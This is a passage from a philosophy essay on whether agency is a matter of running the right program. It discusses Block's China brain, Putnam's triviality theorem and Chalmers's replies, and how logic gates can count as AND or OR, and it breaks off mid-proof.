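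A coarse description doesn't prove, however, that other materials can satisfy it. Polger and Shapiro distinguish two meanings of "abstract". A number is an abstract object, while a description is abstract if it leaves out details. Describing water as "the stuff that fills the oceans" leaves out its chemistry, but that doesn't mean water could be anything except H₂O. Similarly, a description of an agent that doesn't mention neurons leaves open whether anything without neurons could fit it.

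### The nation of China

Ned Block's article *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978) describes an imaginary case in which the government of China agrees to realise a human mind for an hour, using its citizens as the material. Each of the country's billion people gets a two-way radio that connects them to other citizens and to an artificial body. Each follows a few simple rules, such as pressing a certain button if a certain light comes on while satellites overhead display a certain letter. The letter represents the current state of the whole system. Together, the citizens carry out the machine table that describes a person's mind. In many later versions of the example, each citizen plays the part of a neuron instead.

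If functionalism is true, the system has the same mental states as the person it copies. Block thought this doubtful, especially for experiences. If the copied person has a headache, it is hard to believe that China and the artificial body together also have one, in addition to whatever the citizens feel. Many philosophers regard the example as one of the strongest objections to functionalism.

The example is a much weaker objection to computationalism about agency. Suppose that the copied person is thirsty and the artificial body reaches for a glass of water. None of the citizens needs to be thirsty or even know there is a glass. To predict what the body will do next, an observer should think about what the copied person would want and ignore what the citizens want. The system also runs the program that computationalists say makes the copied person an agent. Dennett and the computationalists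 therefore have good reasons to call the system an agent. This conclusion isn't especially strange, since people already say that companies want to enter a market or have changed their plans, and Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that such statements can be literally true.

Some views of agency conflict with this answer. If wanting water requires feeling something, then doubts about whether the system has experiences are also doubts about whether it has goals. Those who think an agent must maintain itself would object that the network of radios does nothing to keep itself in existence. Putnam added a condition to prevent a swarm of bees from counting as a single subject of pain, and that condition would exclude the nation too.

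Block considered that clause arbitrary. In his counterexample, tiny aliens build spaceships that behave exactly like elementary particles. A traveller to their part of the universe eats the local food, and after some years the aliens' ships have replaced all the ordinary matter in her body. Her brain works as it always did, so it would be odd to say that she no longer has a mind just because aliens pilot the particles she is made of. If Block is right, we shouldn't use a clause like Putnam's to exclude agents that have other agents as parts either.

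A computationalist might also doubt that the nation could copy anyone. Cao doubts similar cases, including Aunt Hilary, an ant colony that can hold a conversation in a story by Douglas Hofstadter. Cao argues that the laws of nature would prevent such systems from having the right organisation, so the stories misdescribe them. The citizens of China would certainly struggle to keep up with neurons, because a neuron can fire many times in the quarter of a second or so that a person takes to react to a light. At best the nation would run the program in slow motion, and its artificial body would be an agent only in surroundings that also changed slowly. That makes the example less realistic, but it doesn't change what a computationalist should say about a nation that was fast enough.

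### Medium independence

The arguments about brains and nations assume that computing differs from merely being physically complicated. In *Physical Computation* (2015), the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini tried to define this difference without relying on what a computer's symbols represent. On his account, a physical system computes if it is a mechanism whose function is to process "medium-independent vehicles" according to a rule. A vehicle is a physical variable, such as the voltage in a circuit. It is medium-independent if the rule depends only on differences along particular dimensions of the vehicle, and not on its other physical properties. A calculator's circuits, for example, respond to voltage whatever their colour. Engineers can build mousetraps in many ways too, but a mousetrap has to act on mice, whereas a computer could use voltages, gears or something else.

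Maley (2023) argues in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation* that this definition faces a dilemma, which depends on how we could find out that a vehicle is medium-independent. One way is to study which properties the system responds to. Neurons pass this test because their firing depends on voltage and not on colour. But an ordinary door lock also passes, because it responds only to the heights along the edge of the key, whatever the key's material, and its function is to process those heights. Lawn sprinklers, torque wrenches and bicycle gear shifters also compute by this standard, so the definition includes far more than Piccinini wanted.

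The other way is to start from a rule that someone has defined without mentioning anything physical, as a computer's designers do when they specify what happens to 0s and 1s. This excludes locks, but it also excludes brains, because nobody designed the brain or wrote such a definition for it. The theory is therefore useless to anyone who thinks that people are agents because of the programs their brains run.

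Maley considers several ways to exclude the lock while keeping the brain. Requiring a function doesn't help, because locks and sprinklers have functions. Requiring discrete values, such as 0s and 1s, would exclude analogue computers, which Piccinini meant to include. Maley proposes requiring representation instead. The differential gear in a car lets the wheels turn at different speeds, and engineers used the same device in mechanical computers to do arithmetic. The gear's rotation stands for a number only in the computer, so the gear computes only there. But Maley admits that nobody has a complete theory of representation. If only agents can make one thing stand for another, this solution would also face Jaeger's charge of circularity.

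Computationalists about agency have an easier reply, which is to accept that locks compute. Chalmers already holds that every physical system implements some computation. The claim that agents run programs of a certain kind doesn't require programs to be rare, and a lock's program, which opens the door for one series of heights, isn't plausibly an agent's program. Maley's dilemma is therefore a bigger problem for Piccinini, who wanted to separate computers from everything else. But this reply still needs a definition of implementation strict enough that locks don't also run the programs of agents.

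Polger and Shapiro instead object that medium independence doesn't establish multiple realisability. Piccinini sometimes defines medium independence to mean that even a system's inputs and outputs are multiply realisable, but that assumes what he needs to prove. If it means only that some physical properties matter and others don't, it is true of almost every cause. A ball's colour doesn't affect how fast it rolls down a slope, but that doesn't make rolling a computation. Neither definition shows how many materials have the properties that matter in a brain.

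### How much the material matters

Computationalism doesn't require an agent's program to run on many materials. Cao argues that functionalism doesn't need multiple realisability, because it can still explain minds by their organisation even if only brains have that organisation. Similarly, someone could believe that people are agents because of the programs they run, and that only living cells can run those programs. This person would agree with a type physicalist about which things are agents but disagree about why they are agents.

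The thesis therefore survives these objections best in a conditional form. If a system is an agent because it runs a program, specified to a certain level of detail, then anything else that runs the program at that level, in suitable surroundings, is an agent of the same kind. Which materials can run it is a question for neuroscience and engineering, and the answer depends on the level of detail. Many materials could probably run a program that follows a chemical trail as a bacterium does. A robot and an octopus could both be agents that hunt crabs even if they shared almost no finer-grained states. It is much less certain that anything unlike a brain could have every belief, mood and habit of a particular person.

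## Whether any object can be said to run any program

Computationalism about agency has content only if some objects don't run an agent's program. Several philosophers have argued that, on the simple mapping account of implementation, almost every object runs almost every program. A rock would then run whatever program makes a person an agent. A computationalist would have to either accept that rocks perceive and have goals, or give up the claim that running the right program is enough for agency.

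### The pail and the wall

The philosopher Ian Hinckfuss proposed an early version of the argument, which William Lycan reported in 1981. A pail of water contains a huge number of microscopic processes. Hinckfuss suggested that some of them might, by chance, match the steps of a human being's program for a short time, if the processes were paired with the steps in a suitable way.

In 1990, John Searle made the bolder claim that "the wall behind my back is right now implementing the Wordstar program" (quoted in Rescorla, *A Theory of Computational Implementation*). He reasoned that some pattern in the movement of the wall's molecules has the same structure as WordStar, a word processor. *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation* (Sprevak, 2012) points out that a typical wall contains more than 10²⁵ atoms, all in motion. But a large number of atoms doesn't guarantee that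 their motions include the required pattern, and Searle didn't show that they do.

### Putnam's theorem

In 1988, Hilary Putnam gave a proof that every ordinary open system implements every finite-state automaton that has no inputs or outputs. Open systems are objects that their surroundings affect, which includes nearly every object. Putnam took the proof to show that the computational theory of mind, which he had proposed in the 1960s, could not explain what minds are.

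A simple automaton might have two states, A and B, where A leads to B and B leads to A. Starting from A, it goes A, B, A, B. A rock also passes through states between 12:00 and 12:04. At each instant it is in some maximal state, which is its complete physical condition down to the last particle. We can call the set of maximal states it passes through in the first minute s1, the set for the second minute s2, and so on up to s4. We can then group s1 with s3 as a, and s2 with s4 as b.

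| Time | Set of maximal states | Group | State of the automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00–12:01 | s1 | a | A |
| 12:01–12:02 | s2 | b | B |
| 12:02–12:03 | s3 | a | A |
| 12:03–12:04 | s4 | b | B |

Throughout the four minutes, a leads to b and b leads to a, as the automaton's table requires. On the simple mapping account, the rock therefore implements the automaton. For an automaton that went A, B, C, A, s1 and s4 would form one group, and s2 and s3 would each form their own. A program with a million steps would require dividing the four minutes into a million intervals.

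The proof needs four assumptions:

- The rock is never in the same maximal state twice. Otherwise one state might belong to both a and b. Putnam argued that radiation from natural clocks affects every open system differently at each moment. Chalmers replies that signals from several sources might cancel out, but he grants the assumption because a theorem about all non-repeating objects would be bad enough.
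- Physical fields vary continuously. Putnam uses this to argue that being in a causes the rock to go into b.
- Any collection of physical states counts as a state, however little its members have in common.
- The mapping has to fit only what actually happens during the chosen period.

Peter Godfrey-Smith rejected the third assumption in 2009, arguing that the physical states in a group must resemble one another. This seems reasonable, because nothing unites s1 and s3 except Putnam's decision to group them. But many ordinary physical states also group together dissimilar arrangements. As Sprevak notes, two very different arrangements of moving particles can have the same thermal energy, and a computer can store the same symbol as signals in different components. Chalmers doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural groups that would rule out groups like Putnam's.

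In 1996, Jack Copeland objected that Putnam constructs his mapping in the wrong order. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Copeland held that a genuine description of a computing system fixes the mapping first and then uses the computation to find out what the system will do. Putnam instead starts with the automaton's run and fits the mapping to it. To say that a rock was playing chess, someone would have to work out all the moves before labeling the rock's states, so the rock couldn't help them choose a move.

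The theorem matters beyond the philosophy of mind. Curtis-Trudel, in *Computation in Context*, points out that it depends on hardly anything about an object except how many states it has. Suppose a laptop takes time proportional to n² to sort n numbers. An engineer would explain this by saying that it runs selection sort rather than the faster merge sort. If the laptop trivially runs both, the explanation fails. Similarly, knowing that a robot runs a certain maze-solving program would not help anyone predict its path, because the robot would also be running programs that choose other paths.

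### What the rock would have done

Chalmers replies that an implementation must follow every row of its table reliably, and the rock's actual transitions are not reliable. The rock went from a to b that morning, but a slight change in its surroundings, such as one extra photon, could have put it in a state outside both groups. To show that the first state determines the next one, Putnam also fixes what the surroundings do during the next interval. Chalmers objects that this is no more interesting than saying that if we fix the rock's next state, its next state is fixed.

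Putnam's construction also doesn't cover rows of the automaton's table that are never used during the run. If the automaton has further states C and D, and C leads to D, then a rock that runs it must have a state that counts as C and would lead to one that counts as D. The construction provides no such states. It matches only one run of the automaton, which Chalmers calls a trace, and many different automata can produce the same trace.

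The heater controller has two states, IDLE and HEAT. Starting from IDLE, the readings COLD, COLD, WARM take it to HEAT, HEAT and IDLE. If the air around the rock happens to give those readings, we can count s1 and s4 as IDLE and s2 and s3 as HEAT, and the rock's states will match the controller's. If the second reading had been WARM, the controller would have gone from HEAT to IDLE, but nothing about the rock ensures that warmer air at that moment would have taken it from s2 to a state that counts as IDLE. The rock would probably have entered a state that it never enters on the actual run, and the mapping doesn't label that state. The rock also sends no current to a heater, so it doesn't produce the table's outputs unless we count something else as ON.

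However, Chalmers discovered that even if we require reliable transitions, a rock can run any automaton without inputs, provided it contains a clock and a dial. The clock reliably passes through a series of states, and the dial stays wherever someone sets it. A wristwatch sealed inside the rock could supply both. Let [i, j] be the state in which the clock is at i and the dial is at j. Suppose that in our automaton, A leads to B, B leads to A, and C leads to A. If the dial is at 1, the rock goes through [1,1], [2,1], [3,1] and [4,1], which we label A, B, A, B. The state C hasn't come up, so we label [1,2] as C, and then [2,2], [3,2] and [4,2] as A, B, A. Now every transition holds reliably. If the dial had been at 2, the rock would have started in C and gone to A. The same method works for any automaton without inputs.

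The watch isn't enough for the heater controller, which has inputs. The watch moves from its second state to its third whether the air is cold or warm, but the controller has to do different things in the two cases. To pass, the object needs a part that responds to its surroundings. Chalmers showed that if an object's outputs are already right, it only needs a dial and a recorder that enters a different state for every possible series of inputs. After three readings, for example, the recorder could be in any of eight states, one for each possible series of COLD and WARM. We can then label each state with whatever state the chosen automaton would be in after that series.

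A rock would still fail if ON has to mean a current in the heater's wire. But any device that heats the room correctly and contains a recorder and a dial would implement every automaton with the same outward behaviour. It would run both the two-state controller and a version that tracks whether the number of cold readings in a row is odd or even. Putnam had drawn a similar conclusion about automata with inputs and outputs, and thought it reduced functionalism to behaviourism, the view that mental states are just patterns of behaviour. This conclusion would also remove the main difference between computationalists and Dennett, because systems that behaved alike would run the same programs whatever went on inside them.

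Some philosophers doubt that counterfactuals should matter. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) accepts for the sake of argument that a rock doesn't implement the whole automaton, but defends the weaker claim that every open system implements, over a limited time, the trace of an automaton running a program. This objection is serious if a trace is enough for a mind. Someone might think it is enough for experience, because it is odd that a person's present pain should depend on states their brain never enters. The objection is less serious for agency, because acting to further a goal involves being ready to act differently if circumstances change. For example, a cheetah isn't chasing a gazelle if it would have run along the same path whatever the gazelle did.

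### Parts that vary independently

Chalmers concedes that finite-state automata are too easy to implement, but he thinks they are the wrong model of a mind. Their states have no internal structure, whereas a brain has many parts that change separately and affect one another. He therefore relies on combinatorial-state automata, whose states are lists of values, and requires a separate part of the physical system for each value.

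A slightly more cautious heater controller illustrates the difference. It switches off only after two warm readings in a row, so it must remember the latest reading, S¹, and the one before, S². Its state is the list [S¹, S²], and when it receives a new reading I, it follows the rules

S¹′ = I and S²′ = S¹.

The program turns the heater off if both new values are WARM and otherwise leaves it on. To implement this, a device needs one part that holds S¹ and another that holds S². If an engineer changed the second part from COLD to WARM, the first part would have to stay the same, and the device would then have to follow the rules for the new combination. In Putnam's construction, a set of states of the whole rock represents the whole list of values, and no part of the rock represents S² alone.

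The requirement becomes stricter as the number of parts grows. An automaton with a thousand two-valued parts has 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, possible states, and the corresponding parts of the physical system must interact correctly in all of them. Chalmers thinks hardly any physical systems could meet this requirement, so the claim that a brain does is no longer trivial.

### Sprevak's criticisms

Sprevak accepts that any good account of implementation needs independent parts, but he argues that Chalmers hasn't explained what makes them independent. Without that explanation, writing the state as a list adds nothing, because a single number can encode a whole list. For the cautious controller, let COLD be 1 and WARM be 2, and encode [S¹, S²] as 2^(S¹) × 3^(S²). The four lists become 6, 12, 18 and 36, giving an ordinary four-state automaton with the same transitions, so if ordinary automata are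 trivial to implement, this one is too.

Chalmers suggests that each item on the list should correspond to a distinct region of space. Sprevak replies that this excludes genuine computers. A device could store several values in the same place at different frequencies. Some early computers stored data as pulses that travelled through the same tube of mercury and differed only in their timing. Modern computers also move data from one memory location to another during a computation.

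He argues that distinct regions are not enough either. Suppose a rock has several neighbouring regions. Each is an open system, so by Putnam's theorem it implements any automaton without inputs. We can then treat the physical conditions at the borders between regions as signals between them, and label those conditions however we like. The rock as a whole will seem to follow the combinatorial table.

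This last criticism is weaker than the others. The construction begins by matching an actual series of states, whereas Chalmers also requires each region to respond correctly to signals that its neighbours never sent. Sprevak says that extending the construction to cover these signals would not be hard, but he doesn't do it, and Chalmers's reply depends on the extension being hard. A better definition of independence is still needed. Mallah tries to provide one in *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations*, using criteria based on information instead of location.

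Sprevak also questions whether lists of values can describe every kind of computer. A Turing machine keeps its data on a tape and its instructions in a separate reading head. To get from square 1 to square 15,000, the head has to pass over every square in between. Chalmers turns both the tape and the head into items on one list, where any item can affect any other directly. The resulting automaton can give the same answers as the Turing machine, but nothing in the list distinguishes data from instructions. For computationalists about agency, this matters only if an agent's program has to keep things like data and instructions separate. If it does, Chalmers's definition would wrongly count as agents some systems that get the right results without keeping them separate.

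Another criticism concerns the mapping between physical and abstract states. Sprevak asks what sort of relation this can be, and whether it requires mathematical objects to exist. But the same questions arise when a physicist assigns a number to a temperature, so they give no special reason to doubt that machines compute.

### How many automata get through

The counterfactual requirement looks better when we count how many automata an object could implement. The heater controller's table has four rows, and each row could contain either of two next states and either of two outputs, so there are 4⁴ = 256 possible tables. Suppose we keep the thermostat's two groups of strip positions, two ranges of air temperature and two conditions of the wire, but swap their labels freely. Only four of the 256 tables then describe how the thermostat would behave. In two of those four, HEAT and IDLE have changed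 places.

The fraction shrinks quickly for larger systems. A device with n states and no inputs could have any of nⁿ tables. It actually has one, and relabelling its states can produce at most n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 others or repetitions of it. The fraction that gets through is therefore at most

n!/nⁿ.

For ten states this is about 0.04%, and for a hundred states about 10⁻⁴². If an object's causal structure could change to suit each table, every table would pass.

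This count is consistent with Chalmers's result about clocks and dials because it covers automata with as many states as the device itself. A clock and a dial provide many physical states for each state of a small automaton, so those physical states can be grouped in almost any way. The count also assumes that someone has already divided the physical system into discrete states, which is easy for a microchip but difficult for a brain. It won't satisfy a critic who wants each object to run exactly one program, because even a tiny fraction of an enormous number of programs can be a large number. Computationalists about agency can accept that an object runs many programs, since they need only deny that a rock runs an agent's program.

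### Later accounts of implementation

Piccinini's mechanistic account excludes the rock because the rock's parts have no functions. The account also allows for mistakes. Suppose a computer that should calculate f(i) overheats and produces something else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the causal account implies that the computer has correctly computed some other function g, whereas Piccinini can say that it failed to compute f. This is useful to a computationalist about agents, because agents make mistakes too. But the account must then explain where the parts' functions come from. If they come from evolutionary history, a perfect copy of an agent with no ancestors is as much of a problem for functions as it is for goals.

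Anderson and Piccinini (2024) proposed a different test called robust mapping. Every computational state must have a physical state that maps onto it, and the physical transitions must match the computational ones. Each physical state must also be exactly as informative about the rest of the computation as the computational state it stands for. The encyclopedia gives the example of a rock warming in the morning sun from temperature T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. If T and T+2 stand for 0 and the other two for 1, the rock seems to go through the states 0, 1, 0, 1. But someone who knows that the temperature is T+2 also knows that this is the third step, and the symbol 0 doesn't contain that information, so the mapping is not robust. The mapping for Putnam's rock fails in the same way, because s3 and s1 both count as A but come at different points in the run.

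The test doesn't rely on functions or natural groups, but it may exclude too much. Someone who knows that a thermostat's strip is barely touching its contact can predict that the heater will probably switch off soon, which they couldn't tell from the state HEAT alone. Applied strictly, the test would therefore exclude an ordinary wall thermostat. It suits digital chips, because engineers design them so that small differences in voltage don't affect later steps.

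Rescorla treats implementation as a basic concept instead of trying to define it. He says that a physical system implements a computational model if and only if the model accurately describes it. One of his examples is a model of a lift that has a door and serves two floors. Its four states combine "door open" or "door closed" with "first floor" or "second floor", and its inputs are four buttons. Searle's wall can't implement this model because the wall has no door and doesn't travel between floors.

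But Rescorla accepts that some models describe only structure. One version of the lift model replaces its states and buttons with symbols that have no meaning beyond their places in the table. For such models he has to rely on conditions that Chalmers and others have proposed, and he says nobody has yet answered every triviality argument. These models matter most to computationalists who expect neurons and microchips to run the same agent's program. Rescorla defends the lack of a definition by pointing out that scientists use concepts such as force and virus without defining them in simpler terms. This defence works well for computer science, but it is less help to someone who wants to explain agency in terms of computation and can't say what computation is.

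Curtis-Trudel suggests that we can accept that a rock runs every program without making claims about computation trivial. He proposes that a system implements a program only relative to a labelling scheme, which groups its physical states and assigns each group a computational state. Similarly, a pile of playing cards is fifty-two if we count cards and one if we count decks. With enough ingenuity we could give it almost any number, but the question "How many cards?" has one right answer. Putnam has to use a new scheme for every automaton. Once we fix one scheme, such as a range of voltages for each symbol, whether a circuit runs a given program is an empirical question. Engineers and scientists have good reasons to prefer some schemes, such as those that make a device reliable or fit what they know about neurons.

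This explains how the computational descriptions scientists use can be nontrivial, but it leaves a problem for the claim that an agent is whatever runs the right kind of program. If running the program under at least one scheme is enough, the rock is an agent. If the scheme has to be one that scientists have reason to use, whether something is an agent seems to depend on scientists, and Chalmers wanted to avoid both results.

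Schweizer (2019), in *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered*, accepts the simple mapping account and gives up the claim that running the right program is sufficient for a mind. He supposes that scientists discover the program of the human mind and that a critic then finds a mapping on which a bucket of water runs it too. He answers, "Yes, and so what?" He argues that a theory of mind should start from what people can do, such as holding a conversation or planning a journey, and the bucket does none of these things. The program helps to explain a person's abilities only if it fits what the person says and does and the mapping follows the brain processes that produce this behaviour.

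Schweizer's position deals with the bucket more simply than any of the others, but it abandons computationalism as a claim about what agents are. On his view, a program is a good description of some systems that are already agents for other reasons. He calls this the computational stance and compares it to Dennett's intentional stance. He also has to say which causal processes and which behaviour matter. Many of his requirements resemble those that Chalmers and Piccinini build into their definitions of implementation, but he uses them to select useful explanations rather than to decide what really computes.

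### Whether agents decide what computes

Some accounts avoid triviality by giving agents a role in what counts as a computation. In 2014, Horsman and colleagues proposed Abstraction/Representation theory, which treats computing as something that a user does with a physical object. A student who wants to add two numbers encodes them as button presses on a calculator, lets its circuits change, and decodes the shapes on its screen as a number. Under this theory, the calculator doesn't compute unless someone or something does the encoding and decoding. Horsman and colleagues didn't require the user to be human or even conscious.

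That makes the theory vulnerable to another version of the rock problem. If a rock could count as its own user, it could be computing anything under a suitable encoding. Fletcher (2018), in *Computers in Abstraction/Representation Theory*, therefore requires the user to be an agent, which he defines as something that can understand the abstract objects and encodings involved, measure what the physical system does, and gather evidence about whether its theory of the system is correct. This includes humans and excludes rocks. Requiring the agent to understand the encoding also rules out the endlessly complicated encodings that a rock would need.

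Combining this account with computationalism about agency is circular. A system is an agent because its parts carry out a certain computation, but they carry out a computation only if an agent uses them to do so. Suppose Anna is an agent because of what her brain computes. Then some agent has to encode problems into her brain and decode the results. If that agent is another person, Ben, his brain needs a user too, and so on without end. If Anna uses her own brain, she must already be an agent before it computes anything, so the computation can't be what makes her one. People also acted for many thousands of years before anyone had the theory of neurons that a user would need to encode the problems and decode the results.

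Fletcher's account is not circular by itself, because he doesn't say that agents are computations. He leaves it to cognitive scientists to find out which systems have the abilities he lists. He also accepts that bacteria may not compute by and for themselves, even if scientists find it useful to describe them as if they did. A computationalist who adopted his account would have to conclude that a bacterium swimming towards sugar is not an agent unless someone uses it as a computer.

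The same problem affects accounts that mention agents less openly. In an earlier paper, Schweizer describes implementation as a "purely observer-dependent act of ascription", and observers are agents. Rescorla imagines two physically identical machines, one in a society that writes numbers in base 10 and the other in a society that uses base 13. Each divides "115" by "20" and stores "15" as the remainder. This is correct in base 10, but in base 13 the numerals stand for 187, 26 and 18, and the true remainder is 5. Rescorla concludes that only the first machine runs the instructions for finding remainders. If the program an agent runs also depended on such conventions, a person's status as an agent could depend on how other people interpreted their brain.

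Sprevak explains that this matters for cognitive science as a whole because scientists who want to explain minds by computations can't also explain computations by people's beliefs and interests. He finds it easy to block the triviality arguments by letting observers choose the mapping, and easy to avoid dependence on observers by accepting any mapping, but much harder to do both. He prefers to define independent parts by what they represent, but this faces Jaeger's charge of circularity if only agents can make one thing stand for another.

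A computationalist can try to escape the regress by requiring the mapping to meet a condition that doesn't depend on whether any agent has chosen or thought of it. Dennett answered a similar regress about interpreters by requiring only that an efficient description exist. Tyler Millhouse proposed in 2019 that a genuine implementation should have a mapping that a short program can compute. The thermostat's mapping takes a line or two, since the strip either touches the contact or doesn't. Putnam's mapping for the rock has to specify which of its microscopic states belong to each group, and for a complicated program this amounts to writing out the whole run. No agent has to exist for one mapping to be shorter than another. But a program's length depends on the programming language and on how the physical system is described, so the computationalist still has to justify those choices without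 appealing to what agents find convenient.

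## Which computation a system runs when several descriptions fit

A definition of implementation that is strict enough to rule out rocks as computers can still allow a real computer to run several programs at once. *Implementation, individuation, and triviality in computational theories* argues that philosophers often confuse the question of whether a physical system implements a computation in any nontrivial sense with the question of which computation it performs. A system is computationally indeterminate if the physical facts about it fit two or more computations equally well. If agents are computations, this indeterminacy may mean that there is no fact about which agent a particular brain runs, or how many.

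### One gate, two functions

Engineers build digital computers from logic gates, which are small circuits that turn input voltages into an output voltage. In Sprevak's 2010 example, a gate's two inputs and its output are each either 0 or 5 volts, and the output is 5 volts only when both inputs are. To say which logical function the gate computes, someone has to decide which voltage stands for 1 ("true") and which for 0 ("false").

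| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If 5 V is 1 | If 5 V is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |

Suppose a gate outputs 5 volts only when both of its inputs are 5 volts. If 5 volts stands for 1, the gate computes AND, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. If 5 volts stands for 0, the same gate computes OR, which gives 1 when at least one input is 1. Engineers usually let the higher voltage stand for 1, but nothing in the circuit requires this. Swapping the labels changes the function of twelve of the sixteen possible gates with two inputs and one output. The other four only copy or reverse one of their inputs.

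The usual replies to the triviality arguments don't help choose between the two labellings. The gate follows all four rows reliably, its groups of physical states are natural, and nobody has to work out the outputs in advance to find the mapping. It satisfies Chalmers's definition of implementation under both.

It is tempting to say that AND and OR are just two names for what this gate does. That is harder to say about a gate that Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, describes. It has three voltage ranges: low (0–3 volts), medium (4–6 volts) and high (7–10 volts). The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium in every other case. Anyone who wants to describe the gate with only two symbols has to group medium with either low or high. The order of the inputs makes no difference, so six rows are enough:

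| Inputs | Output | If only high is 1 | If medium and high are 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, high | High | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| High, medium | Medium | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| High, low | Medium | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| Medium, medium | Medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| Medium, low | Medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| Low, low | Low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |

The gate computes AND if the threshold between 0 and 1 is above the medium voltage, so that medium counts as 0, and OR if the threshold is below it, so that medium counts as 1. High counts as 1 and low as 0 either way, so the two descriptions group the voltages differently rather than just swapping the names 0 and 1.

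A second gate with the same three ranges gives a high output if exactly one input is high, a low output if both are low, and a medium output otherwise. With the higher threshold it computes XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one input is 1. With the lower threshold it computes OR. If both gates receive the same two inputs and the higher threshold applies, the pair adds them. For the inputs 1 and 1, the AND gate gives 1 and the XOR gate gives 0, which together form "10", the binary numeral for two. With the lower threshold, both gates compute OR, and the pair doesn't add because it gives "11" for the inputs 1 and 1 and also for 1 and 0.

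Shagrir argues that larger machines can have the same property. For any combinatorial-state automaton (one whose state is a list of values), someone could build a system that runs it and also runs a different automaton with as many gates. He thinks such a system is physically possible and probably within reach of present technology, though he accepts that it might be expensive and inefficient. He doesn't claim that every object is like this. He also cites a proof by Fresco, Copeland and Wolf that the differences between gates almost never cancel out once a system has five or more gates of this sort.

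### The argument that content decides

Shagrir uses these gates in what he calls his master argument, which has four premises:

1. A physical system can run several automata at once.
2. When people classify systems by what they compute, they may count one of these automata in one context and another in a different context.
3. Something must therefore determine which automaton counts in a given context.
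4. What determines it is, at least in part, content, meaning what the system's states represent.

To support the second premise, Shagrir compares the three-range adder with an ordinary two-range adder. People who use both for addition would say they perform the same computation, although only the three-range adder also runs the pair of OR gates. If someone later used the three-range adder for a task that needed the two ORs, they would no longer say the two adders were doing the same thing.

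One might object that the third premise is unnecessary, because a piece of wood and a piece of metal can have the same temperature without anything selecting temperature from among their other properties. Shagrir replies that the two adders do share a property in this way, since both implement the adding automaton. But one also implements another automaton, so implementation alone can't explain why people classify it as an adder.

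For the fourth premise, suppose the first three-range gate is part of a sensor that sorts fruit. If low and medium both represent apples and high represents oranges, the gate computes AND. If engineers move the sensor to new surroundings where medium represents oranges, the gate computes OR. Content affects the computation only by determining which voltages belong to the same group, so the gate would still compute AND if low and medium represented green and high represented red.

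This is a strong argument about how people classify machines, but it doesn't refute the claim that agents are computations. Shagrir accepts that a system can implement an automaton without representing anything. He notes that someone who thinks the right computation is enough for a mind can restate the claim in terms of implementation and ignore content. But then a system that implements two automata of the right kind would have two minds. Someone who instead uses content to pick out a single automaton has to explain where the content comes from without the circularity that Jaeger described.

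The argument also works less well for Sprevak's gate. The gate has only two voltages, and grouping them doesn't determine which is 1. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir distinguishes two sources of indeterminacy, how we group the physical states and how we interpret the groups, and argues that content can settle both. He imagines a gate in a robot arm whose output is low only when both inputs are low. If high inputs represent pressure on the left and right sides of the gripping surface, a high output represents pressure on at least one side, so the gate computes OR. In another arm, low inputs represent pressure and a low output represents pressure on both sides, so the same gate computes AND.

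However, the first arm's gate can also be described as an AND of two absences, because its output is low exactly when there is no pressure on the left and no pressure on the right. Both descriptions have the same content. To choose OR, we have to treat the presence of pressure as "true" and its absence as "false". That choice is natural, but it is hard to see what would be wrong with the opposite one.

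### Whether AND and OR are labels for one computation

Dewhurst (2016), in *Individuation without representation*, accepts that nothing inside Sprevak's gate makes it an AND gate or an OR gate. But he holds that the gate's table of voltages fixes its computation, and that "AND" and "OR" are further labels people can attach to it. The gate is different from its mirror image, whose output is 0 volts only when both inputs are 0. In a machine with both gates, anyone can tell them apart by their voltages without knowing which is called AND and which OR. Philosophers call this view structuralism about computation, since it identifies a computation by the physical structure that carries it out.

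Dewhurst treats the three-range gate in the same way, as a device with three kinds of digit whose full table describes everything about its computation. The gate can be described as AND or OR only when someone decides to ignore the difference between two of the digits.

This answer implies that the three-range adder and the ordinary adder do not perform the same computation. Dewhurst accepts this and says that they share an algorithm instead. But no two machines are exactly alike, so he admits that his view might imply that no two systems ever perform the same computation. He suggests letting the relevant experts decide which physical differences matter, much as doctors do for differences between two people's hearts and blood vessels.

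Dimitri Coelho Mollo proposed a less demanding version in 2018. He compares groups of voltages by the part they play, so gates with slightly different voltage ranges can perform the same computation. But he still holds that a gate with three ranges never performs the same computation as a gate with two. Shagrir objects that this doesn't fit how engineers and scientists use computational explanations. Suppose a factory makes a batch of sensors that all work by computing AND, and someone discovers that a few of them also respond to a third voltage range. The explanation of how the sensors work would stay the same, and Shagrir thinks people would still say they all perform the same computation.

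This objection matters to computationalists about agency, who need a sense in which neurons and microchips can run the same program. They can keep Dewhurst's answer and still meet the objection if they accept that a system runs coarser programs as well as its finest one. For example, a heater controller that counts cold readings also runs the simpler two-state program. The three-range gate is unusual because AND and OR are both coarser versions of its full table, and neither is a coarser version of the other. On this view, different machines can share a program, but a single machine can still run several.

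### Doherty's proof

In *Computational Individuation*, Doherty (2021) argues that structuralism has a worse problem than indeterminacy. If computations don't depend on any particular material, a structuralist can't distinguish the digits 0 and 1 by their voltages and has to distinguish them by the roles they play in the system. Doherty gives a proof that the two digits play the same role.

Let f be the operation that swaps the digits, so f(0) = 1 and f(1) = 0. Then for any digits x and y,

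- f(NOT x) = NOT f(x)
- f(x AND y) = f(x) OR f(y)
- f(x OR y) = f(x) AND f(y)

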